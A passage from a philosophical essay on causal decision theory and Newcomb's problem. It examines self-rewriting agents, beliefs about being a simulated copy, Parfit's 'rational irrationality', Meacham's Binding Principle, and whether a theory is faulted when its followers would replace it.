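The argument can also remove the successor's exception for old predictions. Suppose the predictor scans the agent at 6:00 and runs the copy through a simulated 7:00 before filling the boxes. An agent about to rewrite itself must then consider that it may be the copy, in which case the rule it installs determines the forecast. It is in much the same position as an agent that does not know the date of the scan. Unless it is more than 99.9% sure it is the original, it installs one-boxing. The agent still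 follows CDT and changes only its belief about where it is, so a causal reasoner needs only evidence that the predictor works this way.

The result is different if the predictor doesn't simulate the agent at 7:00. It might instead work out which successor the agent will install, then start a copy of that successor in front of simulated boxes, with a false memory of the morning. No copy experiences 7:00, so at 7:00 the agent knows that it is the original and writes the exception. At 8:00 the successor can no longer rule out being the copy, but it still judges policies by its beliefs at 7:00. The successor two-boxes, and so did the copy, so the opaque box is empty. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself would have used CDT at 8:00, taken one box and found the million.

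This argument works only if the agent cares about the original's money even when it is the copy. An agent whose goal is to fill a particular bank account will care, since copying preserves that goal. An agent that cares only about what it will receive gains nothing as the copy, which the predictor will presumably switch off. It therefore considers only the case in which it is the original, and takes both boxes. The forum essay admits that the argument may fail here. Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent, because who a person is changes from minute to minute, and someone who did not care about people very like themselves would have no reason to care about their own future. Still, many people would distinguish between their own future and a duplicate's. A selfish agent also cannot solve the problem by changing its goals at 7:00, because a copy made from a 6:00 scan would still be selfish.

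### Which predictors run a copy?

According to *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a reliable predictor is almost certainly a simulator, because an agent could make its choice unpredictable by using any mental process that the predictor failed to model. But a predictor can still predict well without modeling every such process if few people try to evade it.

*When to take one box, when to take two* describes how someone could build such a predictor today. The predictor sorts people into groups by facts such as their birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It convinces a sample from each group that its forecasts are already reliable, and uses their choices to make forecasts for other people. In one example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor can randomize some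 of its forecasts so that it is right 77% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers. This is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, as long as participants know too little about their own group to guess the forecast.

This predictor does not run a copy of the participant, so a participant who knows the method knows they are not a copy, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal agrees, and supports this conclusion with a simpler case in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, based on which choice is more popular. Either everyone finds the million or nobody does, so two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers. Participants who consider themselves typical will still treat their own choice as evidence of which choice is more popular. When forecasts differ between groups, one-boxers win more on average, but among people with the same forecast, two-boxers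 still get $1,000 more. A defender of EDT can reply that participants do not know which forecast was made for them, and that their choice is evidence about it.

Neal argues that accuracy of around 99.99% would require simulating a person's thoughts in detail, because a choice can depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks. Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, so the simulated person would be conscious. Someone who is sure they have experiences, and thinks simulations have none, can conclude that they are not a simulation. The technology to simulate people this closely may never exist. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, and Neal suspects that some people's choices are too sensitive to small differences for an imperfect copy to match them. Programs are much easier to copy.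 If a program runs in an artificial environment, a faster computer can predict its choice perfectly by running an exact duplicate.

However, it is also easier to predict a program without running it. Someone who knows that an agent follows CDT can work out on paper that it will write an exception for old predictions. No copy of the agent deliberates, so an agent that knows it was predicted this way cannot suppose that it is the copy. The simulation argument therefore does not cover predictors who reason about the agent in general terms, who may include the agent's own programmers.

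An agent that is unsure of the predictor's method will take one box if it has even a slight suspicion that the predictor ran a copy of it. Let *m* be the probability it gives to this. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the original in that case, its probability *s* of being the copy is *m*/2, and one-boxing is better when *m* is above about 0.2%. Predictors who work on paper can foresee this, so they will fill the box for an agent that cannot rule out a simulation.

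### When do beliefs about copies lead to the best policy?

The right value of *s* is disputed when the predictor may not have run a copy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a predictor who is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it runs a copy of the agent and fills the box only if the copy takes one box. On one view, called halfing, heads and tails remain equally likely because the agent would face the boxes either way. The agent then divides the probability of tails equally between being the original and being the copy, so *s* is one quarter. On another view, called thirding, the agent is equally likely to be the original after heads, the original after tails, or the copy after tails, so *s* is one third.

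Both views recommend one-boxing when there is a million dollars at stake. If the opaque box can hold only $2,500, the advantage of one-boxing is:

Halfing: ¼ × $2,500 − ¾ × $1,000 = −$125

Thirding: ⅓ × $2,500 − ⅔ × $1,000 = about $167

An agent that chose its policy before the prediction would prefer one-boxing, because one-boxing would raise the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%. That increase is worth $1,250, and one-boxing costs $1,000. Thirding also leads to one-boxing, but halfing does not.

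Cooper and colleagues prove that this agreement holds much more widely. They define the best policy in advance as the one with the highest expected payoff supposing the agent follows it, which is how EDT would judge policies. This is a more ambitious target than the successor's formula, because it favors one-boxing even when the predictor read the agent's DNA at birth. In their terms, CDT allows a policy if an agent that expects to follow it sees no gain in any other act.

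Their first result covers predictors that behave exactly as if they ran a fixed number of copies of the agent and applied some rule to the copies' choices. In these cases, CDT with thirding allows exactly those policies that, judged in advance, no small shift toward any act would improve, and these always include the best policy. The same is true whenever the forecast varies smoothly with the agent's policy, provided the agent's beliefs about copies reflect how strongly the forecast responds to small changes in that policy. If the forecast varies continuously but not smoothly, models with more and more copies still approach the best policy.

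CDT may also allow much worse policies. *When to take one box, when to take two* includes a predictor who runs three copies and follows the majority. Suppose that each copy and the original take one box with probability *p*. A copy's choice matters only if the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the agent has a three-in-four chance of being a copy:

Advantage of one-boxing = ¾ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

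The advantage is zero when *p* is about 99.983%. That is the best policy in advance, and it beats certain one-boxing by an average of eight cents. But if *p* is zero, the advantage is −$250. An agent that expects to two-box also expects the other copies to two-box, so it thinks one vote for one-boxing would change nothing. By the theorem, CDT also allows two-boxing, which pays only $1,000. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that Cooper and colleagues analyze, CDT allows both the best policy in advance, cooperating about 88% of the time, and the worst, cooperating about 36% of the time.

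The guarantee can fail if the forecast jumps when the agent's policy changes slightly, as it would if the predictor filled the box only for agents that were certain to one-box. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a jump, CDT rules out the best policy whatever reasonable beliefs the agent has about copies. They count beliefs as reasonable only if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy that may exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot arise. The agent must also believe that, if it is such a copy, its choice affects what the copy does.

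The copies must also be able to randomize independently. Cooper and colleagues show this with a variant of the seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. She runs a copy of the buyer and puts $3 in the box that the copy does not take, or in a random box if the copy buys nothing. If the original and the copy toss separate coins, the best policy is to buy a box at random, which earns $0.50 on average. If their coins always match, they choose the same box and the original loses $1, so the best policy is to buy nothing. CDT does not allow this policy, because a buyer that expects to buy nothing believes that a box is worth $1.50 if it is the original, and that its choice makes no difference if it is the copy, so it buys. Programs could easily have this problem, because two runs that use the same stored list of random numbers will make the same "random" choices.

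In the most general version of the theory, the agent gives some probability to being the prediction itself, even if no one runs a copy of the agent. For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, this probability can be one half, which makes one-boxing $489,500 better than two-boxing even if the predictor only studied the agent's genes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that will act exactly as it does. But a forecast in a geneticist's notebook does not deliberate, so it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe that it might be one. The mathematics also applies to things other than predictions, as long as they vary with the agent's policy. If a smoker's policy were evidence about the lesion, a smoker using the same method would give some probability to being the lesion, and so would abstain.

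A causal reasoner would see a benefit in these beliefs only if it already held them, so it would not install them at 7:00 to deal with old predictions. If it is now certain that it is not the forecast in the notebook, it expects one-boxing on that forecast to lose $1,000.

### Deciding before the scan

In the simulation argument, the agent affects the forecast if it is the simulation, or what the original takes if it is the original. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that a single decision can affect both. Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976 and still considers the new view a form of CDT.

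The usual causal diagram shows the agent's act but not the decision that leads to it. Spohn adds a node for the *decision situation*, the combination of beliefs, desires and intentions that leads to a choice, and calls the result a reflexive model. If the predictor responds to the decision situation, arrows run from that node to both the prediction and the act. Deciding to one-box then causes both the predictor to fill the box and the agent to take only that box, so CDT recommends one-boxing.

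Spohn develops the idea with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. If you leave the decision until noon, you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, you can't form the intention tonight. Spohn's solution is to make a decision before midnight that rules out reconsidering, and to drink the toxin the next day. A causal reasoner would agree, because this is the same as rewriting itself at 7:00 to influence a scan at 8:00.

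Spohn does not generally recommend acting for the sake of good news, and he recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, a rational person would avoid having that desire, and so would not smoke.

Newcomb's problem is harder because the agent may not hear about the boxes until after the prediction. Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of the account. *When to take one box, when to take two* objects that people can reach a quite different conclusion when they reconsider a view.

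An agent that rewrites itself using CDT would drop a commitment of this kind. Suppose that at 6:00 the agent's code already contained a disposition to one-box, and the predictor's scan recorded it. If the agent reviews its code by CDT's standards at 7:00, it will replace the disposition to collect another $1,000, and a competent predictor will have foreseen this. The commitment works only in an agent that never reviews it, and such an agent does not use CDT to choose between the boxes.

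An agent without the commitment cannot acquire it retroactively. Its original code influences both the 6:00 forecast and its 7:00 decision. The philosopher Ellery Eells drew a diagram of Newcomb's problem with this structure, where an earlier factor affects both the forecast and the decision. Spohn accepts that two-boxing is rational if that diagram is correct. The disagreement is about whether the decision comes before or after the predictor gathers its information. If an agent is scanned at 6:00 and does not decide until 7:00, the decision comes after, so Spohn's model gives it no reason to one-box.

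### Choosing an earlier policy

Barnett's Oxford philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes *policy-based causal decision theory*. Barnett thinks CDT is right to consider only causal dependence but wrong to ignore predictors and simulations, which respond to how an agent would act in a given situation. Barnett's theory therefore evaluates policies. If the agent's policy causes both its act and the prediction, intervening on the policy changes both, so one-boxing is better in Newcomb's problem.

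For this to work, the policy has to exist before the predictor gathers its information. Barnett treats the timing of a policy as a question that the theory has to answer, and the advice depends heavily on the answer:

| When the agent is supposed to choose its policy | Scan at 8:00 | Scan at 6:00 | Forecast from genes or design notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 7:00 | One-box | Two-box | Two-box |
| When it begins to run, before 6:00 | One-box | One-box | Two-box |
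| Before anything a predictor could use | One-box | One-box | One-box |

The top row is the successor's formula. Only the bottom row covers every old prediction, and it requires the agent to imagine making a choice before the agent existed. In the version of Newcomb's problem that Barnett uses, a psychologist forecasts the agent's choice on Friday, possibly using a gene that determines that choice, and offers the $1,000 on Monday. To affect a forecast based on the gene, the agent would have to choose its policy before it had any genes. Cooper and colleagues mention the possibility of imagining such a choice. But an agent standing in front of the boxes does not cause its own genes, so a causal reasoner needs a further argument for deciding as if it did.

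The timing of the policy also determines which observations the agent ignores. Barnett accepts that an agent following the theory sometimes ignores what it has seen, and considers this a virtue when the agent has to give reliable assurances. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that is supposed to choose its policy before making any observations pays even if it saw the coin land heads at 6:50, provided the predictor responds to its policy, whereas the successor would refuse to pay.

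A causal reasoner comparing these versions at 7:00 has no reason to install an earlier date, just as the successor has no reason to move its dividing moment back. So the reasoner installs the version dated 7:00, which is son-of-CDT. An agent built with an earlier date from the start would usually find the box full after a 6:00 scan, but its programmers would have to choose that date.

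## Is it a fault in a theory that its followers would replace it?

A causal reasoner that expects someone to scan or copy it will stop using CDT if it can. Some critics think this counts against CDT however good the replacement is, because a correct theory of rational choice should not advise its followers to adopt a different one. Defenders answer that asking which rule it would be best to have is different from asking which act is rational.

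### When does a rule recommend itself?

Brian Skyrms raised the issue in 1982, in a passage that Meacham (2010) quotes in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Skyrms calls a sequence of decision problems a "world", and treats choosing one rule for the whole sequence as a further decision problem. A rule may recommend itself for some worlds and a rival for others. CDT recommends itself for a world without predictors or copies, and for a world in which every predictor scanned the agent before 7:00, because the agent sees no gain in becoming a one-boxer for those predictors. It recommends a rival when some of the scans are still to come.

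In Meacham's terms, a "comprehensive strategy" assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face, and a "perspective" is a set of beliefs together with a set of goals. Meacham calls a rule self-recommending from a perspective if the comprehensive strategies that describe how its followers behave are among those the rule ranks highest from that perspective.

Meacham does not expect any rule to pass this test from every perspective, and sets aside three kinds of case. In the first, an agent knows that a coin landed heads but also knows that she will forget this before she can bet on it. A sensible rule may rank "always bet on heads" above what she would do by following the rule, because she will be choosing with worse information. In the second, an agent who cares about the happiness of others expects to care only about money later. In the third, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere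 of the local bar but expects to give in to temptation there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, but a good rule will have her stay at home. None of these agents has grounds to doubt the rule, so Meacham considers only agents who expect to revise their beliefs in the standard way, keep their goals and follow the rule without lapses.

The causal reasoner at 7:00 meets all three conditions. It expects to learn nothing misleading before 8:00, it will still want money, and it is sure that it would follow CDT exactly. It wants a different rule because it foresees that following CDT will leave it with less money.

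Meacham's own example of CDT failing the test involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. She values each piece in proportion to its size, and the whole apple is worth 1 unit. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she must leave Eden and loses 10 units. Accepting one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so CDT recommends accepting each piece, and Eve ends up with −9. A rule of stopping after 100 pieces would have given her nearly the whole apple and let her stay in Eden. Eve therefore has a reason to change her rule although nobody predicts or copies her. But the example depends on the infinite number of offers, since she could safely accept any finite number, and EDT recommends the same choices as CDT.

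### One subject or two

Arbital objects that CDT splits the study of rationality in two. One part is rational choice, which CDT describes. The other is the supposedly irrational rule that a rational agent would force on its future self, which one-boxes or two-boxes depending on when the predictor scanned the agent. Commitments, threats and stubbornness in bargaining all belong to the second part. Logical decision theorists say a single principle covers both, because the rule they recommend for choosing acts is also the one they would choose to have. Arbital suggests that people are so used to "useful irrationality" that they no longer find it strange for rational agents to want to be something else.

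The objection applies a standard from economics, where it is considered irrational to pay $1 to throw a switch and then another $1 to throw it back. New information can change what an agent wants to do, but an agent with constant goals should not be able to predict that its preferences will reverse. An example on Arbital is a rule that we should weigh all evidence in the normal way, except that we should believe whatever Fred from accounting tells us. We would want a reason for treating Fred differently, and a critic can ask for a reason for the successor's exception for old predictions. People who approach decision theory through programming have the more practical complaint that an advanced program that could edit itself would not run CDT for long.

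Yudkowsky and Soares use a blackmail problem with smaller sums to show why followers of their own theory, functional decision theory, would not replace it. The victim can pay $1,000 or lose $1,000,000, and the blackmailer acts only if she predicts payment. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so functional decision theory recommends refusing, even to someone who already has the blackmail letter. That person has no wish to switch temporarily to causal decision theory and pay, because, according to functional decision theory, people who would do so receive more letters. A causal decision theorist would want to commit to refusing before the prediction, but would want to escape the commitment once the letter arrived.

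### Rachel's wish

The usual defense of CDT is that a disposition may be worth having even if the acts it leads to are not worth doing. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT, illustrates this with two characters, Rachel and Irene, in a 1999 book quoted by Arbital. Before they choose whether to accept $1,000, a psychologist predicts what each will do and puts $1,000,000 into the account of anyone who seems likely to refuse. Irene refuses and has the $1,000,000, while Rachel, who follows CDT, takes the $1,000 and gets nothing more.

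Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Rachel replies that the psychologist knew she was the type to take the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks Rachel should admit that she does, and that admitting it doesn't undermine her choice. Irene was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel was choosing between nothing and $1,000. Rachel envies Irene's options, but if she had them she would take the $1,001,000, so her wish does not commit her to approving of Irene's choice.

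Joyce adds that Rachel can do nothing now to alter her type. Arbital objects that she is settling her type now, since "the type that takes the money" means the type whose reasoning ends the way hers is about to end. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about agents whose behavior follows entirely from the past. Causal decision theorists compare several acts for such an agent even though only one is physically possible, so they cannot object to comparing several outputs of its decision procedure on the grounds that only one is logically possible. This shows that CDT is not the only theory that can consider alternatives to what an agent will actually do, but it doesn't show that Rachel should imagine the psychologist's forecast changing along with her choice.

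Unlike Rachel, the agent at 7:00 can become the refusing type before anyone examines it, and CDT recommends that it do so. Joyce's distinction then has to cover an act as well as a wish. At 8:00 the rewritten agent leaves $1,000 behind, and a defender of CDT has to accept that a rational choice has led, predictably and on purpose, to an irrational act.

### Making oneself irrational

Derek Parfit saw nothing wrong with accepting that a theory's followers would replace it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asks whether the Self-interest Theory, on which it is rational to do whatever will make one's own life go best, can require people to become irrational. In one case, which Parfit names after the economist Thomas Schelling, an armed robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. Handing over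 the gold is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the family to stop them from identifying his car. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He then says that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying.

Parfit argues that, on any plausible theory, it was rational for the man to take the drug, and what he does under its influence is still irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality". The case is a counterexample to the principle that acting on a motive cannot be irrational if it is rational to acquire that motive and would be irrational to get rid of it.

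Another of Parfit's examples is closer to the successor, which, unlike a madman, calculates perfectly well. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and always carries out threats, and so enslaves the other. The slave escapes by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats, and comes to believe that ignoring them is always rational. One day the owner of the bomb forgets about this change and threatens to blow them both up unless the former slave hands over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit holds that acquiring the disposition and the belief was rational, but that the refusal was irrational, since it was disastrous for the person who refused and better for nobody. The rewritten AI is in the same position if a researcher blackmails it by mistake and it loses $150 million by refusing to pay $100 million.

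The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, and held that acts are rational if they come from a disposition that it is in one's interests to have. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies that the view gives different answers depending on when the disposition has to be beneficial. The difference matters for the successor. Suppose that the agent becomes a one-boxer at 7:00, a predictor scans it at 7:30, and it chooses at 8:00:

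| An act is rational if it comes from a disposition that ... | Is it rational to one-box at 8:00? |
|---|---|
| the agent had good reason to acquire | Yes |
| the agent still has good reason to think it gained by acquiring | Yes |
| the agent has good reason to think beneficial now | No |

Gauthier began with the first version and moved to the second in response to the coconut case, where the disposition turns out to be fatal. Parfit then changes the example so that the former slave would have died long ago without the disposition, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. On the second version, it is still rational to refuse the coconut and die, because of a past benefit. The third version avoids this result, but it does not support one-boxing at 8:00, when the scan is over and the disposition can only cost the agent $1,000.

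Gauthier also argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the disposition, and that one can tolerate the acts as an unwelcome side effect without calling them rational. In the successor's case, the side effect is leaving $1,000 behind at 8:00, which is small next to the $979,000 that the rewrite added to its expected winnings.

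Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with an argument about the Self-interest Theory that also applies to CDT. By this argument, CDT's recommendation to become a one-boxer does not support one-boxing. If CDT is true, one-boxing at 8:00 is irrational, whatever CDT recommended at 7:00, and if CDT is false, its recommendations are not evidence for anything. A belief can benefit the person who holds it without being true, which Parfit illustrates with a demon who rewards people for believing that rational agents must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie.

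Critics may still complain that CDT fails by its own standards. Parfit's discussion of the Self-interest Theory suggests a reply. A theory is *self-effacing* if it implies that everyone should believe some other theory. This does not make it self-defeating, because people who switch may achieve exactly what the original theory set as their aim. The causal reasoner that rewrites itself at 7:00 gets a better result by following CDT. Parfit agrees that it is natural to hope for a theory that implies we should believe it, but he sees no reason to assume that the truth about rationality is so simple.

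The defense answers the charge of inconsistency, but it implies that, by CDT's standards, a causal reasoner that can rewrite itself cannot act rationally throughout. If it keeps CDT, it acts irrationally at 7:00, and if it drops CDT, its successor acts irrationally at 8:00. Parfit accepts the same consequence for the man facing the robber, who must either refuse the drug or behave irrationally after taking it. Every plausible theory has this consequence in the robber case, but a logical decision theory avoids it in Newcomb's problem, because its follower can one-box at 8:00 and approve of doing so at both times.

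### Judging acts by how a type of agent fares

Logical decision theorists also point out that agents who follow their theories end up richer. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), objects that this is the wrong way to judge an act. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse. Functional decision theory recommends refusing because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. But this person has already received one and can no longer avoid it.

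In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which choice does better depends on whom we compare. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who always one-box average $990,000 and people who always two-box average $11,000. Yet among people who see the same thing, two-boxers get $1,000 more. They leave with $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the million is there, and with $1,000 rather than nothing if it isn't. An engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime would look at the overall averages. Schwarz considers which agent to build a sensible question, but a different one from which choice is right. The best design also depends on the agent's surroundings, since an engineer should not build a follower of functional decision theory in a world where someone punishes such followers. A commenter objected that with an infallible predictor, no two-boxer ever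 sees the million. Schwarz replied that the examples assume a fallible predictor, and admitted having no proof that comparing people in the same situation is the better test.

An engineer could also get much of the same behavior without replacing CDT, by changing what the agent wants. In Schwarz's example, two clones each serve one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. A clone who cares about the other's years in prison as much as her own will compare the totals. If the other stays silent, silence leads to a total of two years and confession to ten. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is therefore never worse, and CDT can recommend it. Schwarz would not bother to prepare an agent for Newcomb's problem, which practically never arises, but the same method would work there. An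 agent that valued leaving the clear box alone at more than $1,000 would one-box while still following CDT.

If people would benefit from becoming kinder or prouder, we do not usually conclude that their earlier goals were mistaken. A defender of CDT can ask why we should judge a decision rule differently when an agent would benefit from replacing it. A critic can answer that a decision rule, unlike a goal, is supposed to tell an agent how to get what it wants.

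### Other rules and the same test

Alphabetical Decision Theory also recommends itself, but only because its name comes first alphabetically. If we renamed CDT "action theory", the alphabetical rule would pick that instead. Arbital compares self-recommendation to agreement between maps. Accurate maps of a city agree with each other, but inaccurate ones can too. Arbital therefore counts simplicity and consistency in a theory's favor only if its followers can also have true beliefs and do well in a wide range of problems. The two-subjects objection then depends on a judgment about which agents do well, which Schwarz disputes. That judgment matters for CDT, which recommends itself in a world of old predictions even though its followers usually find the box empty there.

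EDT fails the test too. With transparent boxes, EDT recommends taking both once the agent has seen what is in them, because the choice is no longer news about the contents. Before the agent looks, however, EDT values a rule of always one-boxing at $990,000 and its own rule at $11,000. Meacham also discusses a betting example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. Two baseball teams play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one:

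| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win it. If the announcement is "win", EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1. If it is "lose", EDT recommends the same bet, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. A follower of EDT therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of $7 over the series. According to Meacham, a follower of CDT ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and gains an average of $7. Before the first announcement, EDT would recommend paying up to $14 to become someone who always bets on the Yankees.

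The objection therefore counts against both traditional theories, and Meacham sees their failures as an initial reason to look for another rule. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that functional decision theory avoids the objection, but only in "fair" problems, where payoffs depend on what agents do and not on how they decide. They accept that no theory is safe from someone who punishes agents simply for following it. A functional decision theorist who expected such punishment would still need advice about which rule to install, as well as about how to act.

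It is also unclear which problems are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of a functional decision theorist and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The functional decision theorist always loses this game and a follower of CDT might win it, although the punishment depends only on acts. They consider the game unfair to the functional decision theorist, but have no general definition of fairness that explains why. Schwarz notes that causal decision theorists can also call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent cannot affect. By their standard, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on the agent's physical act. CDT never recommends a replacement for such problems, except in infinite cases like Eve's. Whether CDT fails the test therefore depends on whether payoffs can fairly depend on predictions, which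 one-boxers and two-boxers already disagreed about.

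## Does the part left unrepaired count against causal decision theory?

An agent that has made the best possible rewrite still two-boxes on predictions made before the rewrite, and usually finds the opaque box empty. A defender of CDT might blame this loss on the agent's situation instead of its theory. In 2004, the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne made this kind of excuse for cases like Eve's, where a series of sensible choices ends in disaster. If Satan let Eve commit herself to a plan each time he offered her a piece of apple, CDT would allow her to settle on some large finite number of pieces and remain in Eden. She loses Eden only because she cannot bind herself, so they concluded that her case reveals no defect in standard decision theory.

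Meacham turns this idea into a general rule, the *Binding Principle*, under which a bad result does not count against a theory of choice if only agents who cannot bind themselves would suffer it. At every choice, an agent who can bind itself has one additional act for each complete plan, and that act leads straight to the outcome the plan would have produced. The rewrite provides much the same options. Willpower would not be enough, because an agent that always follows CDT cannot resolve at 7:00 to one-box at 8:00 and then do it, since CDT recommends two-boxing at 8:00.

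### A prediction made before birth

If the Binding Principle is right, none of CDT's losses on new predictions count against the theory. A causal reasoner facing an 8:00 scan does badly only if it cannot rewrite itself first, so under the principle its lack of options is to blame.

But Meacham also describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. The agent can bind itself at any time in its life, but never early enough to influence the forecast, so it takes both boxes and probably gets $1,000. Since even agents that can bind themselves suffer this loss, one can't use the principle to excuse it. One also can't complain that the agent should have rewritten itself earlier, as one could if it were scanned at 6:00 and could have rewritten itself at 5:00.

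EDT's best-known losses are different, because binding removes them. When both boxes are transparent, a follower of EDT who can bind herself commits to one-boxing before she looks, and usually finds the million. She does this even if the predictor has already made the forecast, because her commitment can be evidence of the forecast without influencing it.

The same remedy works for the baseball bets. If she can commit to betting on the Yankees before the first announcement, she does as well as a follower of CDT.

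It also works for a problem that Soares and Fallenstein call *Evidential Blackmail*. An AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a company scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the AI perfectly, will ask it for $100 million if there is a scandal or the AI would pay, but not both. Once the AI has received the request, EDT recommends paying, since payment would be evidence that there is no scandal. An AI that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, and one that would refuse loses $0.6 million. Before any request arrives, EDT therefore recommends committing to refuse.

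Binding cannot help a follower of EDT who has known from the start what is in both boxes. She will two-box no matter how early she could have committed herself, and if the predictor is good she will probably end up poor. Meacham denies that this puts her in the same position as the causal reasoner. He thinks it counts against a theory when its followers choose one act even though they can expect to be richer if they choose another. Someone who has always known that the box is empty never expects to be rich if she one-boxes.

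A defender of CDT can try a similar answer. The causal reasoner expects agents who one-box on old predictions to be richer than it is, but it never calculates that one-boxing on such a prediction would *make* it richer. Whether this answer works depends on which kind of expectation matters, and CDT and EDT disagree about that.

### Why Meacham rejects the excuse

If the Binding Principle were true, EDT would do better than CDT, because binding would excuse EDT's losses in these cases but not CDT's loss on predictions made before birth. Meacham thinks the principle is false, and compares it with an earlier attempt to defend CDT. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Weeks ago, Death made a reliable prediction of where the man would be, and will meet him there. Whichever city the man leans toward, he has reason to think Death will be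 there, so CDT favors the other. Some defenders of CDT point out that this difficulty tends to disappear if he can toss a coin that Death cannot predict, which would also give him an even chance of surviving.

Meacham replies that a man with such a coin faces a different problem, and that good advice to him does not make up for bad advice to a man without one. Likewise, saying that an agent would have done well if it could bind itself amounts to saying that it would have done well in a different situation. An agent would also do better if it knew everything, but we still fault a theory for giving bad advice to people who don't.

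A weaker principle is more plausible: if *no* theory could avoid a bad result without binding, it would be unfair to blame one theory in particular. But some theories can. Meacham's own example, *cohesive decision theory*, tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do at the start. It scores each comprehensive strategy by the agent's initial beliefs and goals:

value of a strategy = Σ (initial probability of *w*, given the strategy) × (initial utility of *w*)

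Here *w* ranges over the ways things could turn out, and "given" can be read causally or evidentially. An agent following this rule can avoid Eve's disaster without committing to anything. On the causal reading, the rule resembles son-of-CDT with its dividing moment at the start of the agent's life, so the agent still two-boxes on a forecast made before then. On the evidential reading, the agent one-boxes.

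Wells argues in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that if the followers of two theories are both unable to bind themselves, that inability cannot explain why one group does worse. Wells uses the argument against EDT, but it also applies to the excuse that followers of CDT do worse because they cannot bind themselves. If nobody can rewrite themselves before an 8:00 scan, followers of EDT still average $990,000 and followers of CDT $11,000, so the difference must have some other explanation.

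Without the Binding Principle, a defender of CDT has to account for its losses when an agent cannot rewrite itself, as well as its losses on old predictions. The defender already had to account for the losses on old predictions, because the principle never covered them.

### Is the dividing date arbitrary?

Suppose two infallible predictors each leave a pair of boxes for the agent at 9:00. One scanned the agent at 6:00 and the other at 8:00, and the agent rewrote itself at 7:00. The successor takes both boxes from the first predictor and one from the second, and leaves with $1,001,000. An agent that one-boxed both times would leave with $2,000,000. The predictors are equally accurate, follow the same rule and foresee the same code running at 9:00.

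The successor treats the predictors differently only because of when the agent became able to edit itself. If its engineers had switched on that ability at 5:30, the agent would have rewritten itself then, before the 6:00 scan, and it would have taken one box from each predictor. Critics find it hard to believe that such an incidental fact could determine what it is rational to do at 9:00.

Critics of CDT can also argue that its reason for the rewrite at 7:00 would have supported an earlier one. At 7:00, the agent foresees that it will do worse if its 9:00 self considers only what it can affect at 9:00, so it rewrites itself to prevent this. If it could have rewritten itself at 5:00, it would have stopped its 7:00 self from considering only what it could affect at 7:00, for the same reason. The agent at 7:00 therefore corrects a limitation in its successor that it keeps in itself. Soares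 and Fallenstein call the result unsatisfactory even though it does better than unmodified CDT, and their retro blackmailer exploits this limitation.

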